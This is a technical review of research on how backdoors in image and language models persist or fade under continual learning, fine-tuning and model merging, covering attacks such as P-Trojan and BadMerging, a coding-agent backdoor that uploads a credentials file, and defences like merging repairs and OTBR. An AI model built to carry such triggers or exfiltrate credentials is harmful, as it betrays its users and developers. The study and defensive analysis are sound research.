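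EWC penalizes moving the weights in proportion to the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task and Fᵢ is its estimated importance to that task. This protects a backdoor to the extent that it uses the same weights as the old skill. If the old training data used to estimate importance contained poisoned examples, the penalty may also protect the trigger detector, whereas with only clean data it will protect just the weights that the legitimate skill needs.

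### Ordinary backdoors over five tasks

Guo and colleagues trained an image network on SplitCIFAR10, which divides ten kinds of everyday object into five tasks of two classes each. They planted three existing kinds of backdoor during the first task, then trained the network on the other four with LwF. The first backdoor was the fixed patch from *BadNets*, the second used a trigger that varies with the image, and the third was a clean-label attack, which adds a faint pattern to training images without changing their labels.

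The researchers made heat maps showing which parts of a dog photograph most influenced the network's output. At first the trigger had the most influence, and the network classified the photograph as a cat. After two or three new tasks, the dog's face had the most influence, and the network classified it as a dog again. With generative replay, the clean-label backdoor failed on this kind of image at the second task, the patch at the third and the varying trigger at the fourth.

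From this, Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors do not persist in continual learning, which seems stronger than their averages support. Under LwF, the three attacks had average success rates of 75%, 74% and 73% over the five tasks. A backdoor that worked perfectly for three tasks and then stopped completely would have averaged 60%. So the ordinary backdoors clearly declined, but they must still have worked on a fair share of images near the end.

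### Neurons that later tasks leave alone

Guo and colleagues compared EWC with A-GEM using averages for the whole network, but they also found large differences between layers. The third hidden layer changed most under EWC, the first under LwF and the second under A-GEM. An attacker therefore can't assume that the early layers are always the safest place for a backdoor.

They then looked at single neurons in a larger network trained on SplitCIFAR10 with A-GEM. After the first task, they picked 200 neurons that were important to it and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. The paper's appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90, apparently for the same experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but perhaps one pair averages signed changes, which partly cancel, and the other averages their absolute values. In both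 pairs, the important neurons changed much less than the random ones.

A-GEM has no penalty for changing important weights, so the likely reason for this is that the tasks used mostly different neurons. The largest overlap between any two tasks was 6.4%, so training on later tasks probably had little effect on the neurons that the first one relied on.

To see whether this matters for a backdoor, the researchers put the same backdoor in either the important neurons or random ones, and repeated the experiment twenty times. The backdoor loss stayed low through all five tasks when the backdoor was in the important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards when it was in random ones. This is good evidence that a backdoor's location affects how well it persists, as it did in the robot experiments.

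### Two attacks built to persist

Guo and colleagues used this finding to design an attack on a single task, in which the attacker ties the backdoor to the neurons that the task needs most. Their other attack tampers with the loss calculation in the training code. These are the results on SplitCIFAR10 with ResNet18, a common image network, after an attack that began in the first task:

| Continual-learning method | ASR, one task attacked | ASR, tampered code | Clean accuracy, one task attacked | Accuracy without an attack |
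|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 90% | 95% | 80% | 81% |
| EWC | 90% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| Context-dependent gating | 82% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| LwF | 90% | 95% | 83% | 88% |
| Generative replay | 89% | 94% | 63% | 64% |
| A-GEM | 93% | 92% | 88% | 91% |

The first ASR column is the better test of persistence because the tampered code can retrain the backdoor with every task. The attack was least effective under context-dependent gating, which activates a different set of neurons for each task. Gating may switch off part of the trigger detector when the network moves to another task, but nobody tested that explanation.

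The table doesn't show replay erasing this kind of backdoor more effectively than regularisation. Across three datasets, the single-task attack on ResNet18 averaged 90.8% under the regularisation methods (which for Guo and colleagues include gating) and 89.4% under the replay methods. However, the attack used a larger share of the important neurons under replay because the weights move more there. The similar averages therefore show that an attacker who knows the family of method can compensate for it, not that the two families are equally protective.

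A backdoor can survive even when a network has forgotten much of its legitimate tasks. A ResNet18 trained with generative replay on ten scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task classified only 35% of clean images correctly, but the single-task backdoor still worked on 91% of triggered images.

The attack also worked on text. Guo and colleagues trained BERT to sort newsgroup posts in ten successive tasks, with a baseball player's name as the trigger. ASR averaged 93.4% and was lowest in the last task, at 85%. In the digit experiments, when they started the attack at later tasks, ASR fell by less than two percentage points per task on average. That decline could still matter for a model updated dozens of times, and no sequence in the paper is longer than ten tasks.

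### When ordinary backdoors carry over

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already reported a more pessimistic result with an ordinary backdoor in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*. They tested eleven continual-learning methods, mostly on the scrambled-digit tasks, using a checkerboard in the corner of the image as the trigger. The attacker had no control over training and, in the main experiments, poisoned 5% of one task's training data. With generative replay, poisoning the first task reduced accuracy on triggered images from all the later tasks to almost zero.

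Ordinary backdoors persisted here but faded for Guo and colleagues, probably in part because the two studies measure success differently. Zhong and colleagues count any wrong answer on a triggered image as a success, whereas Guo and colleagues require the attacker's chosen answer. The tasks also differ, since every task in the scrambled-digit experiment has the same ten possible answers, while each SplitCIFAR10 task introduces new objects. The poisoned examples can also affect replay itself, as explained below.

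Neither paper compares its continual-learning methods with plain fine-tuning on the same sequence. That comparison would show whether the backdoor survived because the methods limit forgetting or would have survived anyway.

A backdoor's effect also depends on when the attacker poisons the data. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned the last task instead of the first, generative replay lost only about 30% of its accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks. They suggest that the network's established knowledge of those tasks competes with the new backdoor. However, *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in an unrelated later task could make a model assign the attacker's chosen label to every class, including those learned earlier.

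The content of later training can also determine what it overwrites. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained a second backdoor into language-model agents that already contained one. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original trigger always either stopped working or set off the second backdoor's action. New training seems particularly likely to overwrite a backdoor when it teaches the model a different response to something resembling the trigger.

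### P-Trojan: tying the backdoor to a clean skill

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han et al., 2026) provides the most direct test of replay and freezing. Its attack, P-Trojan, chooses a trigger for which the backdoor gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of a clean task, so training on the clean task should maintain the backdoor. The attacker acts only before releasing the model and doesn't know what the user will do with it.

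Cui and colleagues planted the backdoor in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a LLaMA3.2 model with 1 billion. The models classified film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, but replied that they could not answer when the trigger was present. The researchers then fine-tuned each model in two stages, first on clean film reviews as a cleanup, then on programming problems and school mathematics.

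| Model | Attack | ASR at release | ASR after cleanup | ASR after code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary rare-word trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Edited weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Ordinary rare-word trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Edited weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

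In the smallest model, P-Trojan kept 100% after cleanup and 99% after the second stage. The ordinary trigger disappeared almost completely from the two larger models.

The edited-weight backdoor, planted with an earlier method, BadEdit, kept nearly all of its original ASR, but this may be weak evidence that the backdoor survived. Cui and colleagues used BadEdit's original set-up for this attack, while the target output for the other attacks was a refusal. If BadEdit's target was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor would give that label to about half of the reviews.

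#### Gradient similarity

Cui and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. To keep the calculation manageable, they took the gradients with respect to the model's final internal representation of the text rather than its billions of weights.

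The ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after cleanup. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. These ASR figures match those for the smallest model.

The paper describes the lower value as a conflict between the two tasks. But 0.20 is positive, so the gradient rule predicts that a small step on clean data would slightly strengthen the ordinary backdoor, which instead faded. The gradients may have changed during training, or the steps may have been large enough for curvature to matter. Similarity in the final representation may also be a poor guide to similarity in the weights. The result supports the idea of aligning gradients, but a comparison of only two triggers can't establish how much alignment a backdoor needs.

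#### What the bound says

The paper also gives a mathematical argument. Write s for the gradient similarity. The first result limits the gap between the backdoor loss and the clean loss:

|L_b − L_c| ≤ βd √(2 − 2s)

Here β limits how fast the losses can change, and d is the diameter of the space that contains the model's final representations. Raising s from 0.20 to 0.60 makes this limit about 29% smaller.

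The second result concerns fine-tuning. If δ is the change in the weights, and its length is at most Δ, then

L_b(θ + δ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − vΔGs

G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, and v is a constant that converts gradients in the final representation into gradients in the weights. The squared term allows for damage from a large movement, and the last term is the benefit of alignment. The two terms cancel when Δ = 2vGs/β, so under the bound, the backdoor loss cannot rise up to that distance. Raising the similarity s from 0.20 to 0.60 triples the distance if everything else stays the same.

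The argument assumes that the losses and gradients are bounded as described, that the model has linear or softmax activations, and that the loss on the clean target task does not rise during fine-tuning. The proof also assumes that the weights move along the gradient of that clean task. This is a reasonable simplification for cleanup on film reviews, but fine-tuning on code or mathematics follows different gradients.

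The proof also has problems. The squared term requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, but the stated assumption limits only how fast the loss changes. The last term uses the maximum gradient size, G, where the derivation calls for the actual size of the backdoor gradient. If the backdoor gradient is close to zero, so is the benefit from alignment. Cui and colleagues also don't measure the constants. The bound helps explain why alignment might work, but it doesn't guarantee the persistence they observed.

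### Does 99% persistence depend on replay?

For the larger Qwen model, it does. The main results after code and mathematics come from training that also replayed clean film reviews. Cui and colleagues compared this with two alternatives:

| Second-stage training, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASR | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update of all weights | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.8% |
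| Update of all weights with replay | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Freezing some weights | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.8% |

Without replay or freezing, P-Trojan's success rate fell by a third, so the paper's claim of over 99% persistence is too broad, at least for a user who simply trains the model on unrelated tasks. The claim holds for the cleanup stage, but in that stage the user trains on the same task the attacker aligned the backdoor with.

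It is less clear whether the smallest model's second stage used replay. The caption to the main results says the second stage used replay, without mentioning exceptions, but the appendix says the researchers added old reviews only for the two larger models. If the appendix is right, the smallest model kept 99% without replay. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also kept 99% in a test that put code and mathematics before cleanup, but the test's description doesn't say whether it included replay.

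In the plain update, the backdoor and the legitimate skill declined together. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.30% after cleanup to 80.83% after training on code and mathematics. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model kept roughly 70% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 67% of the backdoor. The two percentages are probably this close by chance, but a shared decline is what one would expect if the backdoor depended on the skill. The drop in accuracy also violates the bound's assumption that performance on the clean task does not get worse.

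Replay did not preserve every backdoor. In the two larger models, the ordinary trigger stayed at 0% and 2% after the same second stage with replay. Another attack, which optimised its trigger to produce the desired answer but did not align the gradients, fell from 77% to 29% in the LLaMA model. Replaying clean data seems to protect a backdoor mainly when training on those data already supports it. Replay may further weaken an unaligned backdoor.

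Freezing protected the backdoor just as well, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% under the other methods. The backdoor may have persisted partly because the model learned so little from the code.

A frozen model can also store new behaviour outside the frozen weights. *Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) studies image models whose main weights stay fixed while small sets of additional inputs, called prompts, are trained on each new task. Its attack reached an ASR of almost 100% after five bird-recognition tasks, while a simpler version reached between about 10% and 58%, depending on the method and on the images used to design the trigger. The backdoor has to work through the prompts, which keep changing, so freezing the main network doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive. The simpler version may also have scored lower because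 it never transferred to other contributors' images, rather than because the model forgot it.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a trigger optimised to produce one answer may become an inherent trigger, which works even on a clean model. Its success after continual learning would then be weak evidence that a planted backdoor had persisted. Nguyen and colleagues changed their training loss to reduce this effect. Cui and colleagues' main results don't include the ASR of the P-Trojan trigger on a clean model, which would have been a useful check.

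### Aligned backdoors without replay

More recent work on coding agents, language models that edit and run software, suggests that alignment helps even when nobody replays old data. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent upload a credentials file when a particular comment appears in the code. A developer then trained the model on clean examples of successful work and afterward used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving software problems.

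| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after clean examples | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after clean examples | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

All the ordinary backdoors started at 100% ASR. For the strengthened version, the attacker kept the same trigger but trained the model further before release to make the backdoor stronger and align its gradient better with clean training. In separate tests, Zhan and colleagues varied either strength or alignment while holding the other roughly constant. Greater strength and closer alignment were each associated with a higher ASR after fine-tuning.

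The benefit is large, but these backdoors still faded considerably more than P-Trojan did during cleanup. The attacker knew that the developer would train a coding agent but did not have the developer's data, and the model had to carry out a specific command instead of just refusing to answer. Planting the backdoor also cut the largest model's success rate on a standard set of software tasks from 33.7% to between 5% and 7%, so a developer who checked its ordinary performance before training it would have reason to reject it.

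Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. Zhan and colleagues also tested triggers placed near the start of the agent's work, and with these the ASR of the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the rise may be chance, and they say it is unclear whether such increases are reproducible. More importantly, a later training stage may leave a backdoor about as strong as the previous stage left it, so the number of stages is a poor guide to how much of the backdoor remains.

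### When the replay memory contains the trigger

So far, replay has meant clean examples. If the stored examples themselves contain the trigger and the attacker's answer, the developer retrains the backdoor at every update. Suppose a fraction q of the replay memory is poisoned in this way. The gradient rule becomes

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η [g_b · g_new + (1 − q)(g_b · g_old) + q‖g_b‖²]

The last product is never negative, so the poisoned examples always push the backdoor loss down. If new tasks start to weaken the backdoor, its loss rises and its gradient usually grows, so the poisoned examples push the loss down more strongly. The attacker no longer needs to align the backdoor with a clean skill or hide it in stable neurons.

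Zhong and colleagues saw this happen with generative replay. They poisoned a task containing the digits 0 and 1, then looked at the images the replay generator produced while the network learned its third task. The generator had learned to reproduce the checkerboard trigger and had also added it to images of 2 and 3, which came from a clean task. Deleting the attacker's original images at that point would not have removed the trigger from later training.

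An attacker could also tamper with the memory after the developer has collected clean data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) simulates an attacker who can change the stored examples of a network intrusion detection system but cannot access the model's weights. The attacker changes the label of every stored example, and the system trains on the wrong labels at each later update. This is not a backdoor, because there is no trigger and the damage is not confined to special inputs. But it shows that the memory needs its own protection, because an attacker can use it to influence future training without touching the model.

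Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026) argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* that poisoned replay is even more dangerous in contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar inputs similar internal representations and to keep different inputs apart. They argue that if poisoned examples pull the representations of triggered inputs towards the attacker's chosen class, each replay will reinforce this similarity, and even replacing the final classifier may not remove the backdoor.

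The mechanism is plausible, because the BERT backdoors described earlier also worked through the model's internal representation and survived the addition of a new classifier. But Alfous and Kuniyilh report no experiments to support their rating of replay amplification as "strong" in contrastive continual learning and merely present in ordinary continual learning. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same poisoned memory and sequence of tasks, then compare their ASR after each update. It would also need a run with a clean memory, to distinguish a backdoor that persists on its own from one that the developer keeps training back into the model.

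## Why do most ordinary backdoors fade when models are merged?

Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor's weights almost unchanged if fitting the new data doesn't require changing them. Merging, by contrast, multiplies the attacker's whole task vector by a coefficient that is usually well below 1, and a backdoor trained to work at full strength often fails when scaled to a third or a sixth of that.

By the definition of a backdoor vector, the attacker's task vector has two parts: the task vector that honest training would have produced, τ_clean, and the backdoor vector b. The merged model is therefore

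θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ_clean + b) + the other contributors' scaled task vectors

The merged model contains the backdoor scaled by the merging coefficient λ, which is typically 0.3 in task arithmetic and 1/n in a simple average of n models. Both methods apply the same coefficient to every weight, so an attacker can't avoid this scaling by choosing particular weights for the backdoor, even though that worked well against fine-tuning in robots.

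### A toy example

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a photograph of a dog as a cat when it contains a trigger. Define the lead as the score for "cat" minus the highest score for any other class. In this invented example, the lead is −4 without the attacker's contribution, and the attacker's full task vector adds 10:

lead = −4 + 10λ

The backdoor works when the lead is positive, so it needs a coefficient above 0.4.

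| Coefficient | Where it might arise | Lead for "cat" | Does the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's own model | +6 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Average of two models | +1 | Yes |
| 0.4 | The threshold | 0 | Tie |
| 0.33 | Average of three models | −0.67 | No |
| 0.3 | Task arithmetic | −1 | No |
| 0.17 | Average of six models | −2.33 | No |

At 0.3 the trigger still raises the lead from −4 to −1. But "cat" is not the highest-scoring class, so this image counts as a failure in the attack success rate (ASR).

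The threshold varies from image to image. If two more triggered images start at −2 and −6, they change over at coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6. The ASR over the three images is then 100% in the attacker's model, 67% at a coefficient of 0.5, 33% at 0.3 and zero at 0.17. A real test set contains thousands of images with different thresholds, so a merge can leave a backdoor working on some of them.

The same coefficient also shrinks what the attacker's model learned about classifying ordinary images, but that skill often survives merging. One reason is that the base model often has much of the skill already, whereas it has no such head start on a backdoor with an injected trigger. For example, if the correct answer to an ordinary image has a lead of −1 + 5λ, it starts only slightly behind, and a coefficient of λ = 0.3 is enough to put it ahead. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues merged versions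 of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. CLIP averaged 59.09% accuracy on their six tasks before any fine-tuning, and task arithmetic raised this to 76.51%.

Merging favors the intended skill even more when every contributor trains on the same task. Their task vectors are then similar, so averaging keeps most of what they share, but only one of them contains the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.56 between task vectors trained on CIFAR100, a dataset of 100 kinds of object. If ten vectors of equal length all have that similarity to one another, their average is about 78% as long as each of them, while the backdoor vector shrinks to 10% of its length. Length is only a rough guide to ability, but the difference is large.

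### Where the straight line breaks down

The toy example assumes that the lead rises in proportion to the coefficient. This is the first-order approximation used earlier for a training step, and it holds only while the change in the weights is small. In a real network, a backdoor may need one layer to detect the trigger and a later one to act on it. If the merge weakens both, the backdoor's effect may scale more like λ² than λ. If the lead were −4 + 10λ², the threshold would be 0.63 instead of 0.4, and a coefficient of 0.3 would retain only 9% of the effect.

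Zhang and colleagues found a more direct counterexample. They plotted merged models' features, or internal representations of images, as the attacker's coefficient changed. At a coefficient of 1, triggered images formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As the coefficient fell, their features left the cluster and spread out according to what the images showed. But for one image with a specially optimised trigger, the attack worked at coefficients of 0 and 1 and failed at 0.3. The lead therefore could not have followed a straight line, because a line that is positive at both ends is also positive in between.

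They attribute this to a curved boundary around the attacker's class. That doesn't seem quite right for CLIP, which scores each class by the dot product of the image's features with a fixed set of numbers for the class name. The features that favour one class therefore form a convex region, which means a straight path between any two points in it stays inside. More likely, the features follow a curved path as the coefficient changes.

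The toy example also keeps the starting lead fixed at −4, although the other contributors' task vectors can change it. This effect may often be small for models trained on different tasks, since Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 between such models' task vectors. But it can't always be ignored, because Pawlak and colleagues found that adding another task vector or backdoor vector can strengthen or weaken an existing backdoor.

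The evidence fits a threshold better than a straight line. When Pawlak and colleagues added increasing multiples of a backdoor vector to a clean model, the attack success rate rose sharply while clean accuracy hardly changed.

### Ordinary backdoors before and after a merge

The most useful baseline comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested existing attacks before introducing their own. They used a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and merged six contributed models. The attacker supplied the one for CIFAR100, and the other five recognised cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the image.

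| Backdoor | ASR before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | AdaMerging with Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.3% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| BadNets | 100% | 4.99% | 1.98% | 1.2% | 3.77% | 1.26% |
| Label-consistent | 89.49% | 0.68% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.02% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 8.36% | 2.41% | 1.62% | 5.53% | 2.35% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.88% | 12.89% | 5.44% | 28.29% | 15.98% |

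The fixed patch from BadNets lost about 95% of its attack success rate under task arithmetic and 98% under TIES. Clean merged models gave the attacker's answer on at most 0.3% of triggered images, so the remaining few per cent probably come from a very weak surviving backdoor.

Dynamic Backdoor held up best. It optimises the trigger during fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a trigger may have some effect even without the attacker's weights. In the toy example, this would mean starting at −2.5 instead of −4, which would lower the threshold to 0.25. They write in their introduction that every existing attack falls below 20% after merging, but Dynamic Backdoor exceeded that under two of the algorithms.

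Results differ between algorithms partly because they add different amounts of the attacker's task vector to the merged model. Task arithmetic gives each of the six models a coefficient of 0.3, so the coefficients add up to 1.8. RegMean's coefficients are matrices that add up to the identity matrix, the equivalent of 1, so an equal share would be about 0.17. TIES uses 0.3 too, but only on the largest entries of each task vector. Zhang and colleagues note that RegMean and TIES both keep the merged model closer to the base model. This doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. Compared with task arithmetic, RegMean had a slightly higher average accuracy on the six tasks (77.52%), while its ASR for BadNets was only a quarter as high.

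AdaMerging is harder to rank because the results depend on the attacker's task. With CIFAR100 as that task, Dynamic Backdoor had a higher ASR under AdaMerging than under task arithmetic. With 100 ImageNet classes instead, its ASR was 6.75% under AdaMerging and 25.07% under task arithmetic. The objective AdaMerging uses to choose its coefficients doesn't penalise backdoors. Surgery is an add-on that trains a small module to correct the merged model's features. ASR was lower with Surgery for every backdoor in the table, but because Surgery involves training, dilution alone can't explain the drop.

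Zhang and colleagues also averaged models that different contributors had trained on the same task. As the number of models grew, the ASR of existing attacks quickly fell to zero, while clean accuracy rose and then levelled off. Even a merge of two models was more accurate than the best single model. In this setting, the person merging the models can therefore dilute a backdoor without giving up accuracy.

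Language models can show an even sharper drop. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted an ordinary rare-word backdoor in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The trigger made the model output one fixed word, whatever the task. After they merged it with two clean models, ASR fell from 100% to 0% under all four algorithms tested, including task arithmetic and DARE. However, the backdoored model still lowered the merged model's score on the attacker's own task, recognising paraphrases. Under task arithmetic, the score was 68.2%, compared with 77.8% when all three models were clean.

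### Merging as a repair

If merging weakens backdoors, a user could merge models deliberately as a defence. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed averaging a suspicious model with others that do the same job. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or have any training data. The other models can have backdoors too, provided the triggers are different.

In their main experiments, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on poisoned film reviews, using five kinds of trigger. They then averaged a clean model with each backdoored model separately, or with all five together.

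| Trigger | ASR before merging | With one clean model | All six models | ASR on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words associated with the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

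Averaging with a single model only partly repaired the backdoored model. With six models, each backdoor had a coefficient of one sixth, and ASR came close to that of a clean model. The last column matters because even a clean model often gives the attacker's answer, since there are only two possible labels and some triggers change the meaning of a review. An ASR of 47.5% is only slightly higher than a clean model's, so it doesn't mean that merging failed. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

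The backdoored models helped weaken one another's backdoors because each backdoor was present in only one of the six models. Merging just the five backdoored models still reduced the ASR for rare words to 17.3%. This might not work if several attackers had planted similar backdoors. In image experiments, Pawlak and colleagues found that backdoor vectors with different patches could strongly reinforce each other.

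The repair was less complete on some other tasks, so averaging six models does not guarantee that a backdoor is gone. On a dataset that tests whether a sentence answers a question, the inserted-sentence backdoor still had an ASR of 28.9% after the six-model merge, compared with 11.7% for a clean model.

#### The choice of partner

The effect of a 0.5 coefficient can vary with the clean model used in the merge. Arora and colleagues merged the film-review model containing the rare-word backdoor with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. The ASR was 99.5% after merging with a model trained on IMDB film reviews, 84.8% with one trained on Yelp reviews, and 78.0% with one trained on Amazon reviews. Merging with all three lowered the ASR to 13.1%.

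They don't explain why the IMDB model helped so little. IMDB is usually by far the smallest of the three datasets, so perhaps that model had moved less from the base model and its task vector did less to counter the backdoor. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the backdoored model was trained for nine epochs and its clean partner for three, ASR after merging was 67.3%, much higher than for the other combinations of training lengths.

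In the toy example, longer training could make the attacker's task vector add 15 to the lead instead of 10. The threshold would then be 0.27, so the backdoor would survive task arithmetic at 0.3. Attacks designed for merging can exploit this by enlarging the backdoor vector. Averaging more models gives some protection. In 200 random combinations of one clean and five backdoored models, with varying amounts of training, ASR stayed close to a clean model's.

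Users can't always find out how a public model was trained, so Arora and colleagues took eight sentiment models with unknown training details from the Hugging Face Hub and merged the backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs. ASR dropped significantly for all five triggers. The choice of merging algorithm mattered less than the choice of partner models. In the six-model merge, average ASR was 23.1% with simple averaging and 22.8% with TIES, though TIES did worse when the partner models were trained on other datasets.

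Arora and colleagues require all the models to share an architecture, as any merge does, and also to produce the same kind of output. A sentiment classifier can therefore be merged only with other sentiment classifiers, and a user with an unusual model may not find a compatible one.

#### Later tests on language models

Arora and colleagues also tried their repair on generative language models. One backdoored model produced a malicious string on 98.5% of triggered prompts. Averaging it with one clean model cut this to 2.0%, compared with 59.3% for BERT. A backdoor that has to produce an exact string may need more of its original strength than one that only has to choose between two labels. The repair only partly restored the model's ordinary abilities. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8%, the backdoored one 50.0% and the merged one 55.5%.

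Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, merged language models that judge the work of other models. An attacker with full control of the training data could raise a model's score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The researchers averaged the weights of a judge that gives scores and one that picks the better of two answers, and ASR fell to almost zero. The merged judge could do both jobs, so the models being merged don't always need to produce exactly the same kind of output.

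Dilution explains this result less well. Each judge had a coefficient of 0.5, and in the case Tong and colleagues illustrate, both had learned to favour the same trigger, so one might expect their backdoors to reinforce each other. Perhaps they didn't because one backdoor had to produce a top score and the other had to name a winner.

A small merge can also leave a backdoor intact. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested simple averaging as a defence against an attack designed for merging. The attack success rate (ASR) was 91.67% with two models and above 87.5% with three. It fell as more models were added, reaching 0% with seven, when the attacker's coefficient was 0.14. Even a backdoor designed for merging can fail if the attacker's coefficient is low enough, but merging only two or three models may not lower it that far.

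#### Repair without a partner

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTBR, a method for repairing backdoored models when the user has neither clean data nor other models. OTBR creates the second model for the merge from the backdoored model itself.

OTBR first trains a copy of the network to do worse on random noise with random labels, then finds the neurons whose weights changed most and removes them from the original network. Lin and colleagues had found that these tend to be the neurons that change most when a network unlearns poisoned data. Removing them usually destroys the backdoor but also lowers the network's accuracy, so OTBR merges the pruned network with the original to recover the lost accuracy.

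A plain weighted average isn't enough. Where the pruned network has no neuron, the average contains a weakened version of the original one, with nothing to oppose it. OTBR therefore uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It matches the surviving neurons to similar ones in the original network and uses them to fill the gaps, particularly where the backdoor seemed strongest. Only then does it average the two networks. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object:

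| Backdoor | ASR after pruning | ASR after a plain average | ASR after OTBR | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.56% | 81.13% | 1.08% | 84.98% | 90.11% |
| Blended image | 4.71% | 16.76% | 1.64% | 69.08% | 92.01% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 0.83% | 60.4% | 9.69% | 54.15% | 87.68% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 0.02% | 40.57% | 9.54% | 40.58% | 85.27% |

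For BadNets, plain averaging restored most of the backdoor, while OTBR kept the attack success rate near 1% and recovered most of the accuracy. Whether dilution removes a backdoor therefore depends on what the other network contributes in the places where the backdoor was.

Lin and colleagues tested OTBR on 16 combinations of attack and dataset. It met their criteria for success in all 16, with an ASR below 20% and an accuracy loss of less than 10 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on average and 7.6 at most. They also varied the balance between the two networks for the BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, and the repair worked when the pruned network's share was between 0.4 and 0.8. All these tests used ResNet18-type image networks, so they don't show whether OTBR would work on a large language model.

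## What lets some backdoors survive merging?

A backdoor can survive a small merging coefficient in two ways. The trigger may already push the base model towards the attacker's answer, so the attacker's weights don't need to add as much. Or the attacker may enlarge the backdoor before publishing the model, so that enough of it remains after the merge shrinks it. In the earlier toy example, the first raises the starting lead and the second raises the amount that the attacker's weights add to it.

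### A trigger that works at both ends

Zhang and colleagues' attack for merging, also called BadMerging, takes the first route. It builds on their plots, described earlier, of how a triggered image's features change with the attacker's coefficient λ. When λ is 0, the merged model contains only the base model and the other contributors' task vectors. When it is 1, the merged model treats triggered images much as the attacker's own model does. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the features move roughly along a path between these two states.

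Suppose the path is straight, and call the features at the two ends F₀ and F₁. Then

F(λ) = (1 − λ)F₀ + λF₁

Because CLIP's scores are dot products with these features, the lead of the attacker's class over any rival follows the same rule:

lead(λ) = (1 − λ) × lead(0) + λ × lead(1)

With an ordinary backdoor, lead(0) might be −4 and lead(1) +6, as in the toy example, so the backdoor fails at any coefficient below 0.4. If lead(0) is +1 instead, the lead is positive at every coefficient from 0 to 1, so the attacker doesn't need to know which coefficient the merge will use.

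An inherent trigger makes lead(0) positive. The attacker can't see the other contributors' models, but the base model is a good substitute for preparing the trigger. Zhang and colleagues prepared a trigger for CIFAR100 images using only the base model, then tested it on a task-arithmetic merge of the five other contributors' models. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96.44%, even though the attacker had contributed nothing to this merge. Task vectors from different tasks are nearly perpendicular, so the other five models did little to repair a weakness in recognising CIFAR100 objects.

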